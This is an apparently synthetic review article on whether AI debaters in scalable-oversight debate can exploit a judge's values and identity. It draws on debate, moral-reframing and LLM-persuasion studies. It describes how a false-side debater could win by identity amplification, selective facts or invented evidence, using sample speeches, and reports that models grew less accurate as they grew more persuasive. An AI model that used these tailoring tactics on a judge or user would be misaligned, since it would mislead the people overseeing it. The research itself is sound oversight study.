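# Tailoring arguments to a judge's values and identity in debate

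## What does it mean to tailor an argument to a judge?

In AI safety research, debate is a procedure in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge picks one. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model. Researchers proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do, and have since tried it on reading comprehension, science, mathematics and detective stories.

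Tailoring an argument means fitting it to what the debater knows about the judge, such as by choosing wording the judge likes, reasons the judge finds weighty, or a spokesperson the judge trusts. Trial lawyers and election campaigners do this routinely. Tailoring can help a correct answer as well as a wrong one, since people may take in an unfamiliar fact more readily when it is explained in terms they know. But if the judge would rather not accept the correct answer because it conflicts with the groups and commitments by which they define themselves, tailoring may help the debater with the wrong answer more.

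### Debate and consultancy

Developers train many language models by having people compare outputs and pushing the model towards the ones they prefer. This works only while people can tell good outputs from bad. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, uses "scalable oversight" to mean the problem of rewarding the right behaviour when people can't judge it efficiently.

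Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed setting a second system against the first. Both debaters see the question, state their answers and take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then decides who gave the most true and useful information, and one debater's win is the other's loss. The proposal depends on one claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, a judge who doesn't know the answer can still decide the debate by settling only the last small point on which the debaters differ.

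Irving and colleagues illustrated this with a photograph that both debaters can see and the judge cannot. Each debater may reveal one pixel. The honest debater says that one small rectangle contains a cat's green eye. The liar, who has to maintain that the animal is a dog, says that the green is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that grass would show green at the top or bottom edge of the rectangle. The liar then needs another lie to protect the last one, and this continues until the dispute comes down to a pixel that either side can reveal. The honest side usually won in informal play, but Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

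In this original design, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree. Most later experiments assign one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one, to see whether the judge picks the correct one. "True side" and "false side" refer to these assignments, whatever the debaters believe.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested what an opponent contributes by comparing debate with "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge questions the expert before deciding. The expert's answer is correct half the time. The researchers meant this as a worst case of training on human approval, with a persuasive but unreliable adviser. Judges answered hard questions about short stories that only the human experts had read. They were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. In 52% of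 the judges' errors in consultancy, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, and there was no opponent to point it out. The difference in accuracy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human experts.

Evidence from stronger systems is more encouraging, at least for human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known science and technology. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy did not improve it. Weaker AI judges showed no comparable gain in most settings. Researchers have also begun to use debate in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI judge supplying the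 reward. The judge stayed accurate for much longer when a critic argued against the model's solutions.

### The judge as the weak point

Irving and colleagues recognized early on that a judge's existing beliefs might undermine debate. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the other debater's reply may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Irving and colleagues also discussed belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion rather than by its logic. They expected strong debaters to learn to influence this bias. They reasoned that such strategies would help if belief bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and would do harm otherwise, but they left open which is easier.

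*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Irving and Amanda Askell, extended the concern from judges' beliefs to their loyalties by listing in-group bias among the ethical biases of human judges. Irving and Askell described debate as an amplifier that could make a judge less biased if the judge will drop a bias once someone points it out, or more biased if the judge is glad to hear it confirmed. They suspected that a threshold of judging ability separates these outcomes, but they called this an intuition and did not know on which side most people fall. They also warned that a system might learn to put policy arguments in coded racial language because the arguments convince better that way, which is a clear case of tailoring.

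Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show in order to rely on debate. They expect judges' random errors to cancel out over the course of training, but worry about systematic errors, such as those that come from playing on biases or emotions. They therefore limit the sketch to questions about AI research that don't involve value judgements. An error that follows from a judge's identity is systematic because it goes in the same direction each time the subject comes up.

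### What a judge brings

An invented case illustrates the differences. A town limits the exhaust of diesel lorries on its roads. Asthma admissions at its hospital fall from about 200 a year to 150, and the council takes the credit. A judge has to decide whether the rule caused the fall. He owns a small haulage firm, belongs to a trade association that campaigned against the rule, and distrusts regulation in general. An inhaler programme began in the same spring as the rule, both in this town and in a similar neighbouring town without the rule.

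The judge's prior belief is the probability he gives to an answer before he hears any argument. For example, he might put the chance that the rule worked at 30% because an earlier rule on wood stoves had no measurable effect. Good evidence can change a belief like this directly.

He also has values. He thinks people should run their own affairs, and that anyone who burdens others should have to justify it. His values affect which outcomes he welcomes and which reasons he finds weighty, but they don't affect how many people went to hospital. Irving and Askell cite research by Graham and colleagues that traces political differences to the different weights people place on basic moral considerations. Two people who weigh these differently could agree on every admission figure and still disagree about whether the rule was worth having.

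The judge's identity consists of the groups and commitments by which he defines himself. He is a haulier, and he opposed this rule alongside other hauliers. He therefore has a stake in whether the rule worked, because accepting that it did would mean accepting that they were wrong, and perhaps saying so at the next meeting.

These things often occur together, but not always. A free-market economist may share all the haulier's values, readily accept that the rule cut admissions, and still oppose it because of its cost. A nurse who has no objection to regulation may doubt the rule's effect only because she has seen what inhalers can do. Figures might be enough to persuade either of them, but a debater may also have to address what the haulier would lose by accepting the answer.

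The main experiments on debate give debaters little about the judge to tailor their arguments to. In the study by Michael and colleagues, debaters could see the judge's current probabilities in every round, but the questions were about fictional stories in which the judges had no stake. In 91% of the debates, the judge's initial probability was between 45% and 55%. Carro and colleagues recorded their judges' prior beliefs but didn't show them to the debaters.

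### What a debater can change

A debater that knows its judge can change how it frames the argument, which true facts it presents, or the facts themselves. We start with the clash case, in which the true answer is unwelcome to the judge. In this case, admissions in the next town stay near 200, and the rule worked.

| Clash case | Written for nobody in particular | Tailored to the haulier |
|---|---|---|
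| True side: the rule worked | "Admissions here fell from 200 to 150 after the rule came in. The next town had the same inhaler programme and no rule, and its admissions stayed near 200. The rule accounts for the difference." | "Most rules never face a test, and you are right to ask for one. This one did: the next town had the same inhalers and no rule, and its admissions stayed near 200 while ours fell to 150. Nobody here agreed to breathe another man's exhaust, and asking him to stop is only what one neighbour owes another." |
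| False side: the rule did nothing | "An inhaler programme began in the same spring as the rule, and inhalers keep people with asthma out of hospital. Admissions also drift from year to year. The fall needs no rule to explain it." | "The council wrote a rule, hauliers paid for it, and the council took the credit when admissions fell. That same spring, doctors started handing out inhalers and parents made sure their children used them. Anyone who has met a payroll knows which of the two gets results." |

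The frame is how a debater presents the facts. The true side's tailored version presents the rule as a matter between neighbours, so that the haulier can accept the answer without feeling that he has sided with the regulators. This is threat reduction, which lowers the threat that an unwelcome answer poses to the judge's identity. The false side presents the question as a contest between officials and people who do real work, and invites him to answer as one of the workers. This is amplification, which makes the judge's identity a reason for the answer he already favours.

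Both versions of the false side's case also depend on selection, because neither mentions that the next town had the inhalers too and saw no fall. Irving and colleagues allowed for such selection in an experiment where debaters revealed single pixels of handwritten digits to an AI judge. Neither debater could lie about a pixel, but the dishonest one could choose pixels that misled. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) observe in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even a debater limited to correct claims can choose which ones to present, in what order and how to frame them.

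The false side could go further and invent evidence, for example by claiming that admissions in the next town fell just as far, which is untrue in the clash case. Of the three kinds of change, only invention is dishonest in itself. Every argument has some frame, and every argument with a word limit leaves something out, so a debater can frame and omit in good faith or bad. Framing and omission are also harder to refute. An opponent can disprove an invented figure or add an omitted fact, but a frame may contain nothing false to point out. Similarly, Buhl and colleagues concede that a debate over whether a research paper contains untrue claims might miss claims that are true but subtly misleading.

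In the congenial case, the true answer is welcome to the judge. The facts are the same except that admissions in the next town also fall to 150, so the rule did nothing. The claim that was invented in the previous case is now true, and it is the true side's best evidence. That side can tell any judge, "Both towns had the inhalers and only one had the rule. Admissions fell by a quarter in both." For the haulier, it can reuse the speech about the council and the payroll almost word for word and add the comparison at the end.

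The false side must now argue that the rule worked and avoid mentioning the next town. Its general version might be: "Admissions stood near 200 until the rule came in, and then they fell by a quarter. Exhaust irritates the lungs, and lorries now put out less of it." Its version for the haulier might be: "Nobody here agreed to breathe another man's exhaust. The rule put a stop to that, and admissions fell by a quarter."

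### The question, and why an average does not answer it

A side's tailoring gain is the rise in its chance of winning when it tailors, compared with a good argument written for nobody in particular. The central question is whether the false side's tailoring gain is larger than the true side's in a clash case. Suppose the haulier would choose the true answer 60% of the time after two untailored arguments. If tailoring by the true side alone raised that to 68%, its gain would be 8 points. If tailoring by the false side alone raised the false side's chance from 40% to 55%, its gain would be 15 points, larger than the true side's. The congenial case helps check whether the judge's identity explains the difference. If the false side gained more there too, its advantage would come from something else, such as greater freedom to choose its material.

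A recent experiment found a large average effect that leaves the question open. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) generated 68 debates about detective stories with known culprits. In 64 of them, they rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgement, using extra length, professional jargon, logical fallacies or an early point for the judge to anchor on. The rewritten side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect, and the evidence in the story stayed the same. Each of 369 participants judged one debate. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

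That average comes from a model with a single coefficient for both sides. The log-odds that a participant picks side A equal α + βX, where X is +1 if side A has the rewritten arguments, −1 if side B has them and 0 if neither does. The formula doesn't include whether side A is accusing the culprit or the innocent suspect, so an average of 8.6 points could come from a gain of 8.6 for each side, or from 2 for the true side and about 15 for the false side, or the reverse. If the gains add up, equal gains cancel when both debaters use the technique, but if the true side gains 2 points and the false side 15, the true side would lose about 13 points overall.

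The size of the effect does not carry over to tailoring either, because the rewritten arguments were suited to human weaknesses in general rather than to a particular judge. Liu and colleagues also kept only the rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction, which probably made the effect larger than it would be for rhetoric picked at random.

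Pooling different questions can hide the answer in another way. Suppose tailoring mostly helps the side the judge's identity already favours. It would then help the false side in clash cases and the true side in congenial ones. An experiment with equal numbers of each could show that tailoring has a large effect but, on average, neither helps nor hurts the true side, even though hauliers kept getting the clash cases wrong.

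## Does recasting an argument in someone's own moral values persuade them?

A debater who wants the haulier to accept that the exhaust rule worked can argue that nobody should dump his waste on a neighbour, instead of making the usual argument about protecting the vulnerable. Psychologists call this moral reframing, which means supporting a position with moral values the audience holds instead of those usually offered for it. Most of their experiments test environmental messages on American readers. Early experiments found sizeable effects on conservatives, but larger and more recent ones have mostly found small effects or none. Some of the early difference between the reframed and usual messages seems to come from how badly the usual message suited its readers.

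### Why a match of values might help

Most of this research draws on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into five kinds: harm and care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. Feinberg and Willer (2013) explain in *The moral roots of environmental attitudes* that American liberals give more weight than conservatives to harm and fairness, and less to loyalty, authority and purity. The only parts of the theory that moral reframing needs are that people differ in which moral reasons move them and that their politics offers a clue to the difference.

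Arguments that match a reader's values may persuade for several reasons. Feinberg and Willer suggest that such arguments may simply seem more credible and logical. They also suggest that readers may take the writer for someone like themselves, so that a conservative who reads about purity assumes a fellow conservative wrote it. In *How communication about environmental issues can bridge the political divide* (2020), a release from Ohio State University, Kristin Hurst says that reframing shows conservatives that caring about the environment "is not just a liberal issue", so agreeing no longer means siding with liberals. She also advises communicators to find messengers whom conservatives already trust.

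These explanations have different consequences for debate. Debaters on either side can offer reasons the judge finds weighty or sound like members of his group. But only a debater with an unwelcome answer benefits from showing that it doesn't belong to the other camp. If Hurst's explanation is right, moral reframing is a form of threat reduction and should help the true side in a clash case.

### The founding experiments

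Feinberg and Willer first checked which values American environmentalists appeal to. Their coders rated 232 newspaper opinion pieces from 0 to 6 on each of the five moral foundations. The pieces averaged 2.47 for harm and care but only 1.24 for purity, and 51 online videos also appealed most to harm. A typical environmental argument therefore suits liberals better than conservatives, even if its writer had no particular reader in mind.

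For the main experiment they recruited 308 people through Craigslist, an American classified-ads site, and gave each person one of three texts. The harm text described the destruction people cause to nature and urged readers to protect it. The purity text described how contaminated the environment has become and urged readers to clean it. The third text told the history of neckties. Readers who were more conservative scored 0.60 points higher on a scale of environmental attitudes after the purity text than after the harm text, and 0.39 points higher than after the necktie text. Liberals answered much the same whichever text they read. After the purity text, the two groups' attitudes no longer differed significantly.

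By subtraction, conservatives who read the harm text ended up about 0.2 points below those who read about neckties. Feinberg and Willer treat the harm text as having no effect, but that gap accounts for about a third of the 0.60-point difference. Neither figure measures the gain from tailoring, which would require a comparison with a good environmental argument written for no particular audience.

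The experiment also used different photographs for each frame. The purity text came with photographs of smog over a city, a person drinking contaminated water and a forest full of rubbish. The harm text came with tree stumps, a barren coral reef and cracked earth. A conservative might respond to dirty drinking water because it could make him ill, whatever he thinks of purity. The choice of material may therefore explain some of the apparent effect of values.

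The "more conservative" reader in these results is a statistical estimate for someone one standard deviation to the right of the sample's average. That is about 4.4, only slightly right of centre, on Feinberg and Willer's scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative). The sample can't have included many people as committed as the haulier.

The same two researchers then tried the method on four other issues, targeting liberals as well as conservatives. The table gives the matched message's advantage over the comparison text on a five-point scale of support, with 95% confidence intervals.

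| Position argued | Matched message | Comparison text | Advantage among target readers | Advantage among readers on the other side politically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Affordable Care Act (258 people) | Purity: uninsured people mean more disease | Fairness: health care is a right | Conservatives: 0.38 (0.03 to 0.72) | Liberals: none detected |
| High military spending (306 people) | Fairness: the military helps poor people get ahead | Loyalty and authority: the military unites the nation | Liberals: 0.52 (0.18 to 0.86) | Conservatives: none detected |
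| Same-sex marriage (261 people) | Loyalty: same-sex couples are patriotic Americans | The history of skiing | Conservatives: 0.52 (0.02 to 1.02) | Liberals: none detected |
| English as the official language (278 people) | Fairness: a shared language protects immigrants from discrimination | The history of neckties | Liberals: 0.42 (0.07 to 0.77) | Conservatives: none detected |

The matched message did better in all four results, so the method isn't limited to conservatives or to the environment. But three of the four intervals come within 0.07 points of zero, so the true effects could be very small. The comparison texts have the same weakness as before, because each was either an argument suited to the other camp or no argument.

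Some results support the idea that reasons seem weightier when they match the reader's values. Liberals who read the fairness text about the military agreed more strongly that the military reduces inequality, and this statistically accounted for part of their greater support for military spending. Conservatives who read the loyalty text about same-sex marriage said that it resonated more with their values. However, being persuaded by a text may itself lead readers to say that it fits their values.

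Voelkel, Mernyk and Willer later extended the idea to election candidates. Their fictional candidate won more support from conservatives when he defended a left-wing economic programme in terms of patriotism, family and tradition than in terms of equality and social justice. Judging a debate is somewhat more like choosing a candidate than rating a policy, because voters also respond to the person making the case.

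### Replications and larger tests

Wolsko and colleagues (2016), in *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, reported that environmental appeals to loyalty, authority and purity narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives. Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026) tried to replicate this in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*, using a preregistered plan. Appeals to conservative values did not bridge the divide in attitudes or stated intentions in either of their two studies.

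A much larger test gives little support to the idea that conservatives need a different message. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten well-known messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six of the messages shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points. Their effects varied little between Democrats and Republicans, and no message increased donations to environmental causes. Feinberg, Willer and Wolsko are among the co-authors, so the result can't be blamed on sceptics running the method badly.

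One of the more successful messages was about keeping American land pure, according to a summary by ScienceUpFirst, a science-communication project. But if a purity message works about equally well on both parties, matching it to conservatives adds little. An experiment with 705 US adults tested moral reframing more directly by comparing separate messages about loyalty, authority and purity with an ordinary environmental message. None of the three narrowed the political gap in conservation intentions more than the ordinary message did.

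People may also like a matched argument without changing their minds. *Can moral framing reduce climate change polarization?*, a Norwegian preprint, reports a survey experiment with 3,868 people. Participants who put loyalty, authority and purity first tended to reject every appeal for climate action except one, which stressed national interests and respect for local communities. That appeal narrowed the political gap in agreement with the message, but exposure to morally framed appeals had no effect on broader climate attitudes. A debate judge could also like one debater's speech and still think the other debater's answer is more likely to be correct.

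### When the guess about the reader is wrong

Most of these experiments infer a reader's values from their political views, which are often a poor guide. In the experiment on official English, conservatism correlated at −0.53 with the priority people gave to fairness over the other moral foundations, so it accounted for only about 28% of the variation in that priority.

In *Red, blue, and morally alike*, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) asked people for their values instead of guessing them. Across three experiments with 3,455 participants, most liberals and most conservatives had the same top value, care and compassion. Climate messages that matched a person's top value modestly increased outcomes such as concern and policy support across the political spectrum. Messages based on the wrong top value backfired among moderates and conservatives. This preprint is the best evidence for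 moral reframing among the recent studies, and its results may also explain why appeals to the "typical conservative" have done poorly.

*Green and Good?*, a preregistered experiment with 715 US adults, found that matching a climate message to the moral foundations a person endorsed raised neither support for climate policy nor the message's perceived effectiveness. A mismatch, however, lowered perceived effectiveness. The two experiments differ on whether matching helps, but both found that a mismatch can do harm.

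The founding experiments can overstate the benefit of tailoring when they compare matched messages with mismatched ones instead of with a good general argument. Suppose that a general argument moves a reader by 10 points, a matched one by 12 and a mismatched one by 5. Comparing matched with mismatched messages would show a difference of 7 points, although tailoring gained only 2. A debater who misjudged the reader's values would lose 5 points by tailoring. Human advocates seldom reframe arguments unprompted, but language models can write value-framed text for any reader, so learning a reader's values accurately may be harder than writing an argument that fits them.

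### What an average says about the next message

Moral reframing is a form of message matching, which means fitting a message to some characteristic of its audience. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues (2022) pooled 702 experimental tests of messages matched to people's motives and values, and found that matching helped on average. But a debater argues one question before one judge, and so also needs to know how much the effect varies from case to case.

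In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reanalysed 30 meta-analyses covering 1,149 studies. Each meta-analysis compared two versions of a message that differed in one respect, such as whether it used humour or told a story. The typical advantage of the better version was a correlation of about 0.10. If opinions follow a bell curve, about 54% of people who read the better version would end up above the overall midpoint, compared with 46% of those who read the other. Like the gain from tailoring, these figures measure the difference between two messages, both of which may be highly persuasive.

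Deep cultural tailoring, which adapts a message to the values of the reader's culture, is the closest of the 30 to moral reframing. Over 67 comparisons, its average correlation with persuasion was 0.073 (95% confidence interval 0.029 to 0.118), so the average is very probably above zero. The 95% prediction interval, which estimates where the effect of the next similar application will fall, ran from −0.223 to 0.357. A negative value means the untailored message would do better.

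The two intervals differ because they measure different kinds of uncertainty. In its usual form, a prediction interval is

average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here SE is the uncertainty about the average, τ is the spread of true effects from one application to another, and t is a multiplier close to 2 when there are many studies. A confidence interval uses only SE, which shrinks as studies accumulate. More studies give a better estimate of τ but don't make it smaller, because the true effect varies with the message, the audience and the subject. If the true effects follow a bell curve, the published limits for cultural tailoring imply that roughly three in ten new applications would do worse than the untailored message.

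Of the 30 prediction intervals, 28 included both positive and negative values. An average across all conditions could hide a technique that works only under the right ones, so O'Keefe and Hoeken also looked at results for particular kinds of message and audience. With one condition specified, 90 of 93 intervals still spanned zero, as did 211 of 214 with two conditions specified. Not all 30 techniques had enough studies for this check, but where the data allowed it, narrowing the conditions added little reliability.

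The two exceptions were giving more evidence, with an average correlation of 0.225 (prediction interval 0.040 to 0.395), and a sales technique that briefly confuses people before the pitch. A debater choosing between more evidence and a culturally tailored appeal should usually choose the evidence. That probably favours the true side, which tends to have more good evidence, although a false side can also use many weak points to look well supported.

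Behaviour is harder to change than stated opinion, but moral appeals seem to influence it somewhat too. Xu, Mulder and colleagues pooled experiments on whether moral appeals change what people do, and the University of Groningen summarised their results in *Moral appeals have a behavioral impact* (2026). The average effect was small and positive. Appeals worked better when they stressed that not complying is wrong or mentioned that most other people comply, and worse when they sounded pushy. The average effect wasn't negative under any condition the researchers examined. This is compatible with the backfire that Reinero and colleagues reported, because the meta-analysis covers moral appeals in general and doesn't single out messages built on a wrong guess about the reader. Xu suspects that moral language may increase the threat to people's identity on polarised subjects such as climate policy,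 and plans to study this next.

### Persuasion that hardens an opinion

A moral argument can change how firmly people hold an opinion as well as which opinion they hold. Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022), in *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, ran three experiments with 2,151, 1,590 and 1,015 Americans. Some participants read moral arguments about harm, freedom or unfairness, others read practical arguments about cost and inefficiency, and a control group read only a neutral description. The arguments opposed crime-surveillance technology in the first experiment and hiring algorithms in the other two.

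Moral and practical arguments persuaded people about equally. Compared with the neutral description, both lowered support for the technology by 0.42 to 0.78 standard deviations. But the moral arguments made people see their position more as a matter of right and wrong, by 0.16 to 0.55 standard deviations, while the practical ones had a smaller, opposite effect. In the third experiment, participants bargained for money with someone they believed held the opposing view. Those who had read the moral arguments conceded slightly less than the control group, by 0.16 standard deviations.

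Kodapanakkal and colleagues compared moral messages with practical ones, not matched messages with unmatched ones, so they didn't show that a match makes the hardening worse. They think reframing carries the same risk because it relies on the same kinds of moral argument. They also note that people tend to treat moral convictions like objective facts. In a debate, this could help whichever side first gets the judge to see the question morally. If the false side persuades the haulier that the council has insulted honest workers, he may give less weight to the admission figures when the true side presents them. No experiment here tested this, since each participant read one message and heard no reply.

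The findings also suggest that the true side could take the moral question out of the debate and talk about the two towns, instead of looking for a value that makes the rule acceptable to the haulier. In these experiments, practical arguments persuaded people just as well as moral ones, and a debater using them wouldn't have to guess anyone's values.

### Messages the audience already favours

In almost all moral reframing experiments, people read a message that opposes their view. For example, conservatives read arguments for environmental protection, and liberals read arguments for military spending. The true side in a clash case is in the same position, since it has to argue against the judge's view. To test how well the false side would do, an experiment would need to give people a message that fits their moral values and argues for something they already support.

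The founding experiments contain some results of this kind, because every participant read one of the messages regardless of their politics. Liberals' views on the environment were about the same whether they read the harm text or the necktie text. Conservatives supported military spending about as much after reading the text on loyalty and authority as after reading the one on fairness. Neither the fairness argument nor the loyalty argument significantly changed liberals' support for same-sex marriage compared with the article on skiing, although support was 0.44 points higher among those who read the fairness argument than among those who read the loyalty one.

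The scales left little room to measure gains among readers who already agreed with a message, which may be why tailoring seemed to help mainly the side with the unwelcome message. Liberals' average support for same-sex marriage was 4.54 out of 5, so even a perfect argument could have raised it by only 0.46 points. The matched messages moved their target readers by about that much, so an equally strong effect on people who already agreed would have been almost impossible to see.

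In a debate, the false side only needs the haulier to stay hostile to the rule after he has heard what happened in the next town, not to become more hostile. A matched message might help with this even if it has no visible effect when people read it by itself. To find out, researchers would have to give people who already agree either a matched or an ordinary message, then show them strong evidence against it. None of the moral reframing experiments described here did this, so their near-zero results for messages readers already agreed with don't show how much the false side would gain.

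### Policy attitudes and judgements of fact

The other limit is that the experiments ask people whether they support a policy, rather than whether a factual claim is true. If the haulier comes to believe that he owes his neighbours clean air, he has a new reason to want the exhaust rule but no new reason to think that it worked. On a question of fact, a moral argument can help a judge reach the right answer only indirectly, for instance by making the judge more willing to look at the evidence or trust the person presenting it.

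This research mostly measures attitudes to policies, intentions or general concern. The clearest exception is Feinberg and Willer, who also asked readers whether they believed in global warming and whether humans were causing it. More conservative readers scored 0.64 points higher on this belief after the purity text than after the harm text, and 0.42 points higher than after the necktie text. Liberals and conservatives still differed significantly after all three texts, but the relationship between politics and belief was about half as strong after the purity text as after the necktie text.

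This is the closest the research comes to showing a true side winning a clash case by moral reframing. The question has a correct answer that many conservatives find unwelcome, and a message framed in their own values moved them towards it. Feinberg and Willer describe the purity text as being about pollution and contamination, so its readers may have changed their answer without seeing any new evidence about the climate. The text may have made the answer less threatening. It may also have made readers feel warmer towards environmentalism, and so more willing to agree with whatever environmentalists say. A text that works in the second way could spread a false claim just as easily.

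Tailored arguments might change people's factual beliefs indirectly, by increasing trust, but there is little evidence for this. Gligorić, Van Kleef and Rutjens (2025) found that messages tailored to American conservatives didn't change their trust in scientists, according to the review of earlier work in *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists*.

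False messages can also benefit from matching an audience's moral values. *Targeting Audiences' Moral Values Shapes Misinformation Sharing* reports that such a match strongly influences whether people share misinformation, and that this influence can outweigh their ability to think analytically. But people share claims for many reasons besides believing them, such as to amuse friends or show which side they are on. A judge who has to say which answer is correct may be more careful.

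## Does knowing the reader make a language model more persuasive?

Most moral reframing experiments used the same text for every conservative or every liberal. A language model can instead write a new text for each reader. Personalisation means giving a persuader facts about the reader, such as age, politics or personality, to use in its message. A debater facing the haulier might learn that he is 54, owns a small firm and votes for a conservative party, and choose its arguments accordingly.

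On average, personalisation seems to help a little. In the largest set of experiments, it moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 9 points for a typical conversation with a model. In a better-known experiment, GPT-4 with personal data beat human debaters, but this doesn't show how much the data contributed.

### GPT-4 against human debaters

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, recruited 900 people in the United States to debate social and political questions online, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Participants first gave their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The website then paired each of them with GPT-4 or another participant and assigned their sides at random. Participants had about ten minutes to write an opening,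 a rebuttal and a conclusion. They rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before learning their side and again after the debate.

In half of the 600 debates, the opponent could see the participant's survey answers. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to use them "astutely" to make its arguments more convincing. They measured how far participants moved towards the opponent's side, using debates between two people without personal data as the baseline.

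Compared with that baseline, debating GPT-4 with access to personal data raised a participant's odds of agreeing more with the opponent by 81.2% (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). GPT-4 without the data raised the odds by 21.9%, and human opponents with the data lowered them by 15.7%, but both confidence intervals include zero.

The often-quoted figure of 64.4% is the 81.2% rise in odds expressed as a probability. The rise multiplies the odds by 1.812, and 1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644. If one person debates GPT-4 with access to their personal data, a similar person debates a human without such access, and the two are persuaded to different degrees, GPT-4 will have been the more persuasive opponent 64.4% of the time.

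Neither figure isolates the effect of personal data, because GPT-4 also replaced a human opponent. Comparing GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it does isolate that effect. The original article reported this difference as significant, at P = 0.04. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, reported that this was a calculation error. The data raised the odds by 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6% and P = 0.07. By the same conversion as before, GPT-4 with personal data would be more persuasive than GPT-4 without it about 60% of the time, with an interval of roughly 49% to 69%. The experiment therefore didn't show that GPT-4 argues better when it knows its opponent, but the results are compatible with both no gain and a large one.

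Other researchers have taken the 81.2% as the effect of personalisation. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, used it to decide how many participants they needed. They converted it to standard deviations with the formula

d = ln(odds ratio) × √3 / π

which gives 0.33. The corrected comparison between the two versions of GPT-4 gives only 0.22. In their own experiment, 835 people read texts on ten political issues, and GPT-4's personalised texts changed attitudes no more than a neutral text did. They had no general text by GPT-4 to compare, so the failure could lie with the tailoring or with GPT-4's writing.

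Participants in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues also differed from debate judges because they had to argue for one side. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, they tended to move towards the side they had been told to argue. A judge who only reads the arguments might be easier to move. But the haulier has firm opinions, and on the ten topics people felt most strongly about, GPT-4 with personal data no longer had a significant advantage over human opponents (64.2%, interval −14.7% to 216.1%), though the interval is too wide to show whether strong opinions weaken the effect.

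GPT-4 wrote in much the same style with and without the data. Salvi and colleagues suspect that the data changed which issues the model raised. They told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it could make only a few points and had to choose them well.

### The largest test

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had enough participants to detect much smaller effects. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. In each conversation, the model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

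The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. In the first experiment, they added the participant's initial opinion and written reasons for it to the model's instructions. In the second, they fine-tuned models on earlier persuasive conversations, about half of which came with this kind of information plus details such as age, gender, education, party, political knowledge and trust in AI. In the second and third experiments, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a separate reward model, trained to predict how persuasive a reply will be, picked one, sometimes using the personal information and sometimes not.

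| What changed | Extra movement in opinion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personalisation, averaged over all methods | 0.43 (0.22 to 0.64) |
| A reward model picks the replies of open models | 2.32 |
| A reward model picks the replies of models already tuned by their developers | 0.63 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o replaces the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Instructions ask for facts and evidence instead of just persuasion | 2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) |
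| Ten times as much computation goes into training the model | 1.59 (1.07 to 2.13) |

Personalisation very probably has an effect, since its interval excludes zero, but no method of personalising added more than one point in any of the experiments. The average condition moved opinions by 9.4 points, so personalisation added about a twentieth of that. Training's advantage over personalisation is smaller for the models people mostly use, which their developers have already tuned. Adding a reward model to these gained 0.63 points, not much more than personalisation did.

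The amount of information in a conversation mattered more than personalisation. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable factual claims each model made and compared the counts across eight randomly assigned sets of instructions. Each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. By that estimate, personalisation added about as much persuasion as one and a half extra claims.

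Instructions to use moral reframing, one of the eight sets given to the model, did significantly worse than an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to draw out the participant's views before offering any arguments also did significantly worse. Both approaches probably leave less room for evidence. This fits O'Keefe and Hoeken's finding that adding evidence persuades more reliably than cultural tailoring.

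### More persuasive and less accurate

Some of that evidence was wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o with web search to check 466,769 claims, after confirming on a sample that its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims dropped from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5's share dropped from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The March 2025 GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its predecessor, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The reward model made open models more persuasive but lowered their accuracy by 2.2 points.

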